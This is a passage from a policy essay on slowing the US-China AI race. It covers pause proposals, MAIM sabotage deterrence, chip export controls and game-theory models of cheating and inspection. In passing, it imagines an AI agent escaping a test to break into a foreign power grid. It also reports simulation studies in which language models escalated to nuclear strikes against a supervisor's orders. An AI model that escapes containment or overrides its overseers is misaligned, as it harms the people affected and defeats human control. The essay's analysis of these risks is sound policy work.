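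He proposes that the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. With a six-month lead, negotiators would have about six months before China caught up, whereas the first SALT talks took two and a half years. A partial slowdown would give them more time but send a weaker signal.

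### Concentrated power and lost benefits

MIRI's agreement would require governments to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training runs and track individual researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They reply that continuing the race is more dangerous, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave one to ten people in control of it. They would limit the new powers with narrow legal authority, international controls and transparency.

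That is a strong reply if someone is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon. If superintelligence is far off, the monitoring would begin now to prevent a tyranny that may never come. The agreement would also concentrate power in two countries. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that if the United States and China remain dominant, the rest of the world may have little say in governing AI, and an Executive Council of those two states would make that arrangement official.

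The milder appeals raise a related problem, since the companies asking for a slowdown would help define it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's defence, in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that laws take time and companies should set standards in the meantime, with the embedded evaluators checking on them. His November proposals partly meet Karpf's objection, because they would make evaluators compulsory and let a government agency lengthen the waiting period.

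A long halt would also delay any benefits of more advanced AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The draft's exemptions for existing models and particular applications would reduce that loss but not remove it.

Whether a halt is worth the loss depends heavily on the odds of disaster. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, a halt that removed all of that danger would save 800 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would otherwise have prevented a third of those deaths, the halt would have to last 40 years before the delay led to as many deaths as the halt prevented. With a 0.1% chance of extinction, the break-even point comes after about five months. These estimates count only people alive today. Anyone who also gives much weight to future generations will accept a longer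 halt.

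## The case for narrow agreements, deterrence and chip controls instead

Some people who doubt that Washington and Beijing would ever accept such a halt still want to restrain the AI race. They would rely on narrow agreements, threats of sabotage or chip controls, none of which depends on a rival keeping a promise to slow down.

### Agreements that work without inspectors

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. They wrote separate papers for the collection, published by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's research centre Perry World House, and disagree about much else.

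Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Like McBride and Thierer, they think inspectors would have to look deep into a state's secrets, since civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Governments would probably refuse inspections thorough enough to detect cheating, and less intrusive inspections would miss it.

A hotline for AI incidents, like the one Washington and Beijing announced in September, avoids this problem because neither side has to prove that it isn't doing something. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American addresses and have to decide whether it was an attack. Both governments would want China to know that it was an accident, since retaliating by mistake could start a conflict that neither wanted. The warning could list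 the addresses the agent used and when it was active, and Chinese engineers could compare these with their own records without visiting an American data centre.

A state that intends to cheat can leave its accidents unreported, but this mostly spares it some embarrassment, and the victim may assume the accident was deliberate. A cleverer state would attack on purpose and report the attack as an accident. That might work once, but a government can make the same excuse without a hotline.

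Rivals can also both gain from sharing tests for AI malfunctions. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which researchers had five off-the-shelf language models act as leaders of simulated countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models had similar results, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. If American researchers gave China a test that exposed this fault, the Chinese army could keep such models out of its command software, which would make Americans safer. If China ignored the results, Americans would be no worse off.

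Tests for dangerous knowledge are riskier to share. A good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen contains some of the knowledge it tests for, and a weapons laboratory could use the scores to choose a model.

Camp and Bachman (2025), who work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory for nuclear security, suggest several other modest steps in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They propose that the two countries build on their 2024 accord on nuclear command with an official dialogue about military AI, and that their presidents put AI at the top of the agenda when they meet. They also want more engineers and scientists in unofficial talks, where people can explore technical problems without committing their governments. If relations become too bad for any of this, Camp and Bachman suggest that the United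 States work with Britain and Japan instead.

China could agree to all of these steps even if it intended to keep racing. Camp and Bachman themselves call the results of the official talks modest. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold the talks and first met in Geneva six months later. The nuclear accord was the most significant outcome.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a more ambitious arrangement they call an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, such as watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join because governments would pay more for compliant products and shut other companies out of lucrative markets. This could work well on a company that depends on exports, but it would do much less to restrain an army, which could copy a civilian model onto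 its own computers and has no export market to lose. The cartel would therefore do more to help honest states reassure each other than to expose a dishonest one.

States gain little by cheating on narrow agreements, because these agreements don't restrict AI development. For the same reason, they do little to slow the AI race. A hotline can give a government much of what it wants if its main fear is a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it would offer at best a warning of an uncontrollable superintelligence, perhaps too late to act on.

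### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Deterrence is meant to work on a rival that would refuse to sign an agreement, or would sign one and cheat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It starts from the claim that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an irreversible advantage. Other states would have a reason to stop the rival's project because it would endanger everyone if the rival lost control of its AI, and could let the rival dominate everyone else if it kept control.

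Under MAIM, each state watches the other's largest AI projects, mostly through its intelligence services. If a project appears close to threatening a state's survival, that state warns its rival to stop. If the rival continues, the state interferes with the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run so that the model comes out worse. If that fails, it can escalate to open cyberattacks and eventually to physically damaging data centres. A rival that expects this response has little reason to try for dominance. Because both sides can make the same threat, neither has to trust the other.

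The threat of sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) applies to the United States as much as to China. An American attempt to build a decisive lead would invite Chinese sabotage, and MAIM works only if that sabotage would probably succeed. A president who wants to win the race would try to protect American data centres, which would weaken the deterrent.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Under the general test for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the deterring state must clearly communicate what will trigger a response, and its threat to respond must be credible. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

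The timing makes this harder. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage under MAIM has to come before the dangerous AI exists, so leaders would be acting on a forecast. One possible red line is the point at which AI systems do AI research without people. But companies would probably approach that point gradually, and outsiders might not notice when they passed it. States that set the line too early would end up sabotaging ordinary commercial work, but if they set it too late, the model might already be finished and saved.

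Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A state might attack because it feared that a rival could soon use AI to disarm it, even if no AI could ever do that.

The MAIM proposal includes measures to reduce these dangers, such as a clearly communicated ladder of escalation and more openness about activity in data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make this impulse stabilising. On this view, critics should compare MAIM with sabotage that follows no rules.

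That is a fair reply and a good case for agreeing on warnings in advance, but it doesn't show that the threats would work. Openness about data centres would also need a rival's consent and raise the same worries about secrets as an inspection would. So MAIM seems to need some of the cooperation it was supposed to replace.

A rival could also spread its work across many sites. Suppose a saboteur has an 80% chance of disabling any one data centre. If a project had five, and any one of them could finish the work, the saboteur would have only about a one-in-three chance of stopping it. Scattering the chips would slow the project, because they need very fast links. But hiding or hardening data centres is also an obvious response, and Mueller lists both among the ways a state could avert an attack.

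Escalation is probably the most serious problem. Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war, but engineers may mistake it for an ordinary bug, in which case it delays the project without serving as a warning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if covert sabotage stopped working, MAIM would rest on threats of missile attack, which they consider unstable. They do include carefully designed deterrence among the possible alternatives to racing, but they put more weight on cooperation.

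James Fearon, who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, thinks AGI is unlikely to let any state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or build a perfect defence against its missiles. If he is right, China could still deter an American invasion after losing the race to AGI. It would then have less reason to risk a war by bombing American data centres, and Americans would have less reason to believe it would do so.

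Under the proposal, states would also put data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. This makes the threat more credible, but also makes a strike more tempting to a leader who has misread the situation.

### Withholding chips

Chip controls don't require China's agreement, so China has no promise to break. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and applies the rule to many foreign companies because their chips depend on American technology. With fewer good chips, Chinese developers have to train smaller models or wait longer for large ones. The policy relies on cooperation from sellers, cloud companies and other governments, some of which profit from Chinese customers.

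Chinese companies got around the controls by renting computing power from chips in other countries. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of AI chips.

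The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of this capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Most of this renting appeared to be lawful under the rules as Washington then enforced them, so it shows a gap in the controls more than Chinese cheating.

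The extent of smuggling is less clear. According to the *New Toaster* article, some chips probably did go on to China from Southeast Asia, but there may have been little reason to smuggle chips that could apparently be rented legally. If that is right, closing the rental route could lead to more smuggling.

A rival could avoid much of the need for training chips by stealing a finished model's weights or imitating the model through distillation. Chip controls don't prevent either, although the rival would still need chips to run the copy for many users.

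### The rule of 16 November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close the rental gap with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS gives partly military reasons for the rule, saying rented chips could help train models for developing weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, or for cyber-espionage.

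Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from the second requirement if the exporter files certain reports. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

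National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed (in trillions of operations a second) by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. (The US government now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its term for AI.)

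At full speed, 760 H100s could do the computation for DeepSeek-R1 in about two months, though real training runs are slower. A Chinese company could therefore stay under the limit and still train a model that was impressive in early 2025. Data centres that share work count together, so the company could not avoid the limit by dividing one large run between neighbouring buildings. The rule is a serious obstacle to the largest projects, but it is far looser than the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues proposed.

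Enforcement depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. Exporters have to ask whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control those customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tougher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. A buyer could still hide behind a shell company, but renting hundreds of chips for months under a false name is presumably harder than renting them openly.

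The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to say selling computing power as a service was not subject to its export rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law.

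The same rule removed an export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025, but the government never enforced it, and a licence requirement would not have prevented theft of the weights.

### Bargaining power or lost trust

China's foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultation. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing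 China’s access to AI chips* said the rule would not stop China's steady progress in AI. Beijing has reason to say this whether or not it is true, because admitting harm would encourage more controls.

Even so, the rule did not end talks about AI safety. On 19 November, the day it took effect, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). This suggests that narrow cooperation can survive a dispute over chips, at least for a few days. It is much weaker evidence that the two countries could agree to limit development, which would require far more trust.

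Chip controls could make such limits easier for Washington to accept. If China signed an agreement and then broke it, it would have fewer chips to use, and the United States would have more time to respond. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

The United States has traded export rules before. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes how, in November 2025, after trade talks with China, it suspended for one year a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Those talks were about trade, but the suspension shows that Washington is at least sometimes willing to negotiate over export controls.

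A control gives Washington bargaining power only if Beijing believes a concession would get the control lifted. The stated reason for the November rule makes this doubtful, because China could use rented chips for weapons research even if it kept an agreement on AI safety. US domestic politics may add to the doubt. WilmerHale sees signs of a split within the US government over whether to issue the rule, and the Chinese scholar Chen Hong attributes it to political pressure and power struggles between departments. If Beijing thinks Congress would block any relaxation, it has little reason to offer a concession. An offer to lift the control will also lose value as China learns to make better chips.

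The controls also create a more practical problem for verified limits. Under an agreement like MIRI's, China would have to declare its AI chips and let inspectors count them. Some of those chips may have reached China in breach of American law. Declaring them would show Washington where its controls had failed and might expose the suppliers to punishment. As long as the controls remain, China has a reason to hide the chips that inspectors would most need to find. Negotiators could promise not to punish anyone over declared chips, but the United States would then be forgiving the smuggling that its controls are meant to stop.

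## When restraint pays although a rival may cheat

A government that thinks its rival might cheat can still be better off under an agreement than in a race. Whether it is depends on how dangerous the race is, how much undetected cheating would harm the government, and how likely the government is to catch the cheating in time. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to weigh these factors.

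### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who trusts the others waits for the stag. If he expects them to leave, he goes after a hare to avoid going hungry.

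For two states deciding whether to race in AI, the games differ only in which outcome a state likes best:

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Second best | Best |
| It races alone | Best | Second best |
| Both race | Third | Third |
| It holds back alone | Worst | Worst |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state races even if it is certain its rival will keep its promise, so reassurance doesn't help. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating, can stop the race. In a stag hunt, a state that trusts its rival wants to hold back, so reassurance may be enough.

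Expecting defection can also cause it in a stag hunt. Suppose Washington wrongly believes that Beijing has a secret project, and starts its own as a precaution. If Beijing finds out, it has good reason to start the project Washington feared. Both states are now racing, although each would have preferred that neither did. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel threatened and arm in turn. In a prisoner's dilemma, the false belief would have made no difference, since both states would have raced anyway. So if AI is a stag hunt, confident claims that China is bound to cheat could help cause it to cheat. Misplaced trust is dangerous too, because holding back alone is the worst outcome in both games.

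Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the case for racing to AGI treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma. They reject this, partly because they think racing makes a rival more likely to race.

Which game fits probably depends on how dangerous AI is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep improving a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profits, a company keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, as in a stag hunt.

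Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed. Their answers fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games each player prefers a general pause to a general race. Only in a stag hunt would a company keep to the pause once its rivals had stopped, and an interview can't establish whether it would.

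*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that expectations matter. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but built up a risk, which could reach a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, so willingness to take risks did not fully explain them. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the person who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm both sides.

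### A model with illustrative numbers

Suppose a government has to choose between racing and holding back under an agreement. The numbers below are illustrative, not real-world estimates.

- *D* = 100 is the loss from a catastrophe.
- *r* = 0.10 is the chance of a catastrophe if both states race.
- *r′* = 0.05 is the chance of a catastrophe from a cheater's project alone.
- *S* = 30 is the loss from military inferiority if the rival cheats undetected.
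- *q* is the chance that the rival cheats.
- *p* is the chance that the government catches the cheating in time, after which both states race.

Racing costs *rD*, a 10% chance of losing 100, which comes to 10. Holding back costs nothing if the rival does the same. If the rival cheats and the government catches it in time, both race and the cost is again 10. If the government doesn't catch it, it loses 30 from military inferiority and 5 from the danger of the rival's project, or 35 in all. Restraint therefore pays if

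*q*[*p*·*rD* + (1 − *p*)(*S* + *r′D*)] < *rD*

which with these numbers is *q*[10*p* + 35(1 − *p*)] < 10.

The table shows the break-even value of *q*, the highest chance of cheating a government could accept before racing became the better choice. Each of the last two columns changes one assumption.

| Chance of catching a cheater (*p*) | Break-even *q* | If detection comes late | If AI is ten times safer |
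|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Without inspections, the government should still hold back if it puts the chance of cheating below 29%. With a 90% chance of catching a cheater in time, it should hold back even if the rival is more likely than not to cheat. If detection were certain, holding back would be the better choice unless the rival was certain to cheat, because the worst outcome would be the race the government would have faced anyway.

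With these numbers, restraint is never better than racing if the rival is certain to cheat (*q* = 1). But if *S* is only 3, the government loses 8 from undetected cheating and 10 from racing, so it should hold back even against a certain cheater. More generally, unilateral restraint makes sense when *S* is less than (*r* − *r′*)*D*, which is 5 here. A state might meet this condition if the AI it gave up was dangerous but had little military value. It would then have no reason to resume racing after catching the cheater, since it would lose more by racing than by continuing to hold back.

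The value of *r′* is half of *r* because only one state is taking risks. In reality a cheater might be more careful than a racer, since nobody is competing with it, or less careful, since secrecy keeps out independent reviewers. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, if the state isn't very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. A weak cheater might therefore add little danger at first.

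### Late detection, low danger and expected victory

The model assumes that a government that catches a cheater in time loses nothing by having waited. In the "late" column, *p* is the chance of catching the cheater at all, and the government loses another 10 because the cheater already has a head start. A 90% chance of detection then supports restraint only if the chance of cheating is below 47%. Even certain detection would raise this break-even point only to 50%, which is also the break-even point for a 60% chance of catching the cheater in time.

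In the last column, *r* and *r′* are both a tenth as large, so the loss from racing is only 1. Even with a 90% chance of timely detection, the government should race unless it thinks the chance of cheating is below 25%.

The model also assumes an even race. A government that expects to win, as Trump does, has less reason to hold back. If it values its expected advantage at 5, its loss from racing falls from 10 to 5, and the break-even at *p* = 0.6 falls from 0.50 to 0.29. Mutual restraint also does some harm, such as delaying medicines. If that harm is 2, the break-even at *p* = 0.6 falls from 0.50 to about 0.44.

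### When inspection changes the rival's choice

So far *q* has stayed fixed while *p* has varied, as if the rival ignored the chance of being caught when deciding whether to cheat. Suppose instead that the rival considers that chance, and that an undetected cheater gains the 30 its victim loses but faces the same danger, which counts as a loss of 5. It comes out 25 ahead if it isn't caught, and loses 10 in the resulting race if it is. Cheating then pays only if the chance of detection is below about 71%.

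This makes the middle row of the table misleading. At *p* = 0.6 a calculating rival would always cheat, so *q* would be 1 and restraint would fail. At *p* = 0.9 the rival would have no reason to cheat unless it expected the government to cheat first, so better inspection has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Real governments would presumably respond less sharply to changes in *p*, because neither side knows its exact value. But a modest improvement in inspection could still matter a lot if it raised *p* past the point where cheating stops benefiting the rival.

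The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how much the rival fears AI. If the rival thinks AI is ten times safer than in the original numbers, cheating benefits it until the chance of detection reaches about 97%. Inspection therefore has to be almost perfect to deter a rival that isn't worried about AI. This is a stronger argument for the sceptics than the claim that authoritarian states cheat.

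Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study late detection in more detail. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both companies' profits, but it can happen only when the more advanced company's technology is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means keeping the technology level with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither company can do better by changing only its own.

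They find that low danger leads to racing and that high danger can sustain pacing. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so two companies facing the same risks could end up doing either. In one example from this range, a leader facing a rival determined to race earns only about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing, but that is enough to make it race.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay. If the danger is low, pacing fails however short the delay. If the danger is moderate, pacing can survive up to some maximum delay, beyond which a cheater gains too much from its head start. If the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, although both companies might still race. The model is about companies that care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United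 States and China. A government that feared for its citizens as well as its income would have more reason to hold back. However, the model leaves out the risk of military defeat, which would give a government more reason to race.

In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin*, each company also thinks the other might be the kind that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both companies are willing to stop. Faster detection doesn't always help. When trust is middling, it can leave each company with so little to lose by waiting for the other to stop first that neither does, until detection becomes fast enough to make stopping safe. Lifland's proposal that the United States pause first and then negotiate is one way to avoid this standoff, but the United States would have to take the risk that each company in the model would rather leave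 to the other.

### Knowing how close the rival is

An inspector who checks whether a state is cheating will probably also learn how advanced it is. In some models of races, that knowledge makes a disaster more likely.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins. The less safety the winner kept, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Teams also differ in enmity, which is how much a team would mind another team succeeding.

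Suppose there are two teams at the highest level of enmity, so that each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. Skill can range from 0 to 2, and safety from 0 to 1. The formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% |

Teams that know the race is close cut safety to get ahead, whereas teams that know nothing about the race can't tell whether cutting safety would help them. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams would reduce the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Among completely uninformed teams at full enmity, going from two teams to five would raise it from zero to 60%. This suggests states could make a race safer by reducing hostility or merging projects, even without a limit on AI.

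Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply a similar model to two states and add luck, so the state with the higher score doesn't always win. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead is very likely to bring victory. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety a little gives a state a much better chance of winning. If each state knows the other's capability as well as its own, the danger rises only in highly decisive races. In their main example, those are races where a state with a lead equal to a tenth of the whole range of safety wins more than about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, this knowledge reduces the danger, because a state that sees it is far behind has less reason to gamble.

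Their historical examples show how this might work. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if Moscow had revealed its true capabilities. Their example of openness starting a race is Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched the same month as Khrushchev's claim. The two events are hard to separate, particularly since the rocket that launched Sputnik was itself a long-range missile, so these examples do little to test the model.

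Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that if autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, a democracy cuts back more on safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. By the same reasoning, American companies might not stay as careful as Amodei expects if they believed that Chinese companies were reckless.

Neither model allows for an agreement. Each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot watch the other and respond, so information about a rival is useful only for racing. Under an agreement, information is also useful for deterring cheating, because a state that can see cheating can threaten to respond. The models therefore don't show that states should avoid inspections. They do point to a risk if an agreement collapses, because two states that had just inspected each other would begin the race knowing exactly how close they were. Inspectors could reduce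 this risk by reporting whether a state had broken a limit without revealing how capable its AI systems were.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also offer a rival technology in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary draft published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that do AI research, one ahead of the other. Ordinary discoveries bring immediate benefits, but research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Eventually one discovery produces "transformative AI", which gives a lasting advantage to whichever state makes it first. Neither state knows how far away that discovery is.

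Under the bargain, the trailing state stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the trailing state one older discovery, which keeps the gap the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

When ordinary discoveries are valuable and the stakes of winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, both states accept the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. The trailing state prefers to race if the gap is one, because it might win, and the leader prefers to race if the gap is three or more, because it no longer fears losing. If losing were less harmful in this example, the deal would fail at every gap because the leader would have too little to fear.

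Sharing technology with a rival can keep it out of the race where paying it would fail. A leader that pays gets further ahead until it has no reason to keep paying. The rival foresees this and either refuses the deal or takes the money and resumes its research. Sharing technology keeps the rival close enough to threaten to rejoin the race.

Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can survive even if the leader can't see whether its rival is doing secret research, or if the rival can't see what the leader has discovered. This holds only for some parameter values in the model, and the bargain works better, for example, when transformative AI is far off or accidents would do great harm. A little undetected cheating could help by making the deal more attractive to the state that is behind.

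If the United States is the leader, a bargain like this wouldn't hand China the lead, because it is designed to let the United States reach transformative AI first. China might refuse for that same reason, since it would have to watch its rival approach a decisive advantage and trust that the shared technology was worth it. The United States would have to share technology with China, which is nearly the opposite of what its chip controls do now. The bargain would also leave one dangerous project in place of two, so if the leader's own AI is what might escape control, somebody would still have to slow the leader down.

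### Inspections that reassure and expose

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that cheating can't fully explain why states so rarely limit their arms, although it is the usual explanation. A state could always prove that it wasn't cheating by letting inspectors look everywhere. A complete explanation must also account for why states refuse to do this when a deal would save both of them the cost of arming.

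Their answer is a trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, one state might arm, and the other might respond by arming too or by going to war. The first state can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to inspection. Inspection makes cheating easier to detect but may reveal weaknesses the rival could use in a conflict.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, a cheater would arm as fast as it would without a deal, and its rival would notice and respond as fast as it would without one. The deal would leave neither side militarily worse off, and both would save money while it lasted. For the same reason, restraint is worthwhile in the illustrative model at any *q* below 1 once timely detection is certain.

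When inspection also reveals secrets, a deal needs enough openness to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. States can then agree only on what they can monitor from outside.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so answering the inspectors' most important questions could have got him killed. Washington took his refusals as signs of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think a deal that let Iraq prove its compliance without endangering Saddam would have prevented the 2003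 war. That is a strong claim, because it assumes the United States would have given up on removing Saddam if it had known he was complying.

Similar concerns shaped inspections between more equal powers. In the 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile facility at any time, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to its own. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

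AI probably makes the trade-off worse in some ways. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be severe when a limited capability is small, quick to produce or similar to something civilian, because inspectors then need more access. It is also worse when other secrets are nearby. An inspector checking a company's code for a forbidden training run might see the methods that made its permitted models good. Inspectors don't take missiles home from a factory, but a stolen algorithm could help their country immediately, and the country would keep the benefit if the agreement later failed.

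Counting chips reveals less about how a company uses them, so a limit on the number of chips might be easier to inspect safely than a limit on what a model can do. Coe and Vaynman also suggest that a neutral inspector could look at everything and report only whether a state was complying, although each side would have to trust the inspector to keep its secrets. Their model doesn't cover the technical question of whether any of these methods could catch an AI cheater in time.

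### What no model can supply

Coe and Vaynman support their theory with more history than the others do. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they chose the cases themselves, and showing that governments worried about spying doesn't prove that this worry alone prevented an agreement. No one has tested any of the models against a real agreement limiting frontier AI, because no such agreement exists.

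The modellers assume how dangerous AI is, how much military power it will bring, and how honest a particular government will be, so their models can't establish any of these either. When a model has both a racing and a pacing equilibrium, the mathematics doesn't determine which one governments will choose. That may depend on whether leaders trust each other, or on who spoke first.

The models also mostly treat each state as a single actor with stable aims. By contrast, Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. The next president might keep an agreement that the current one would certainly break, and a rival deciding whether to sign has to guess how long each will be in office.

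## What nuclear treaties show about cheating and its cost

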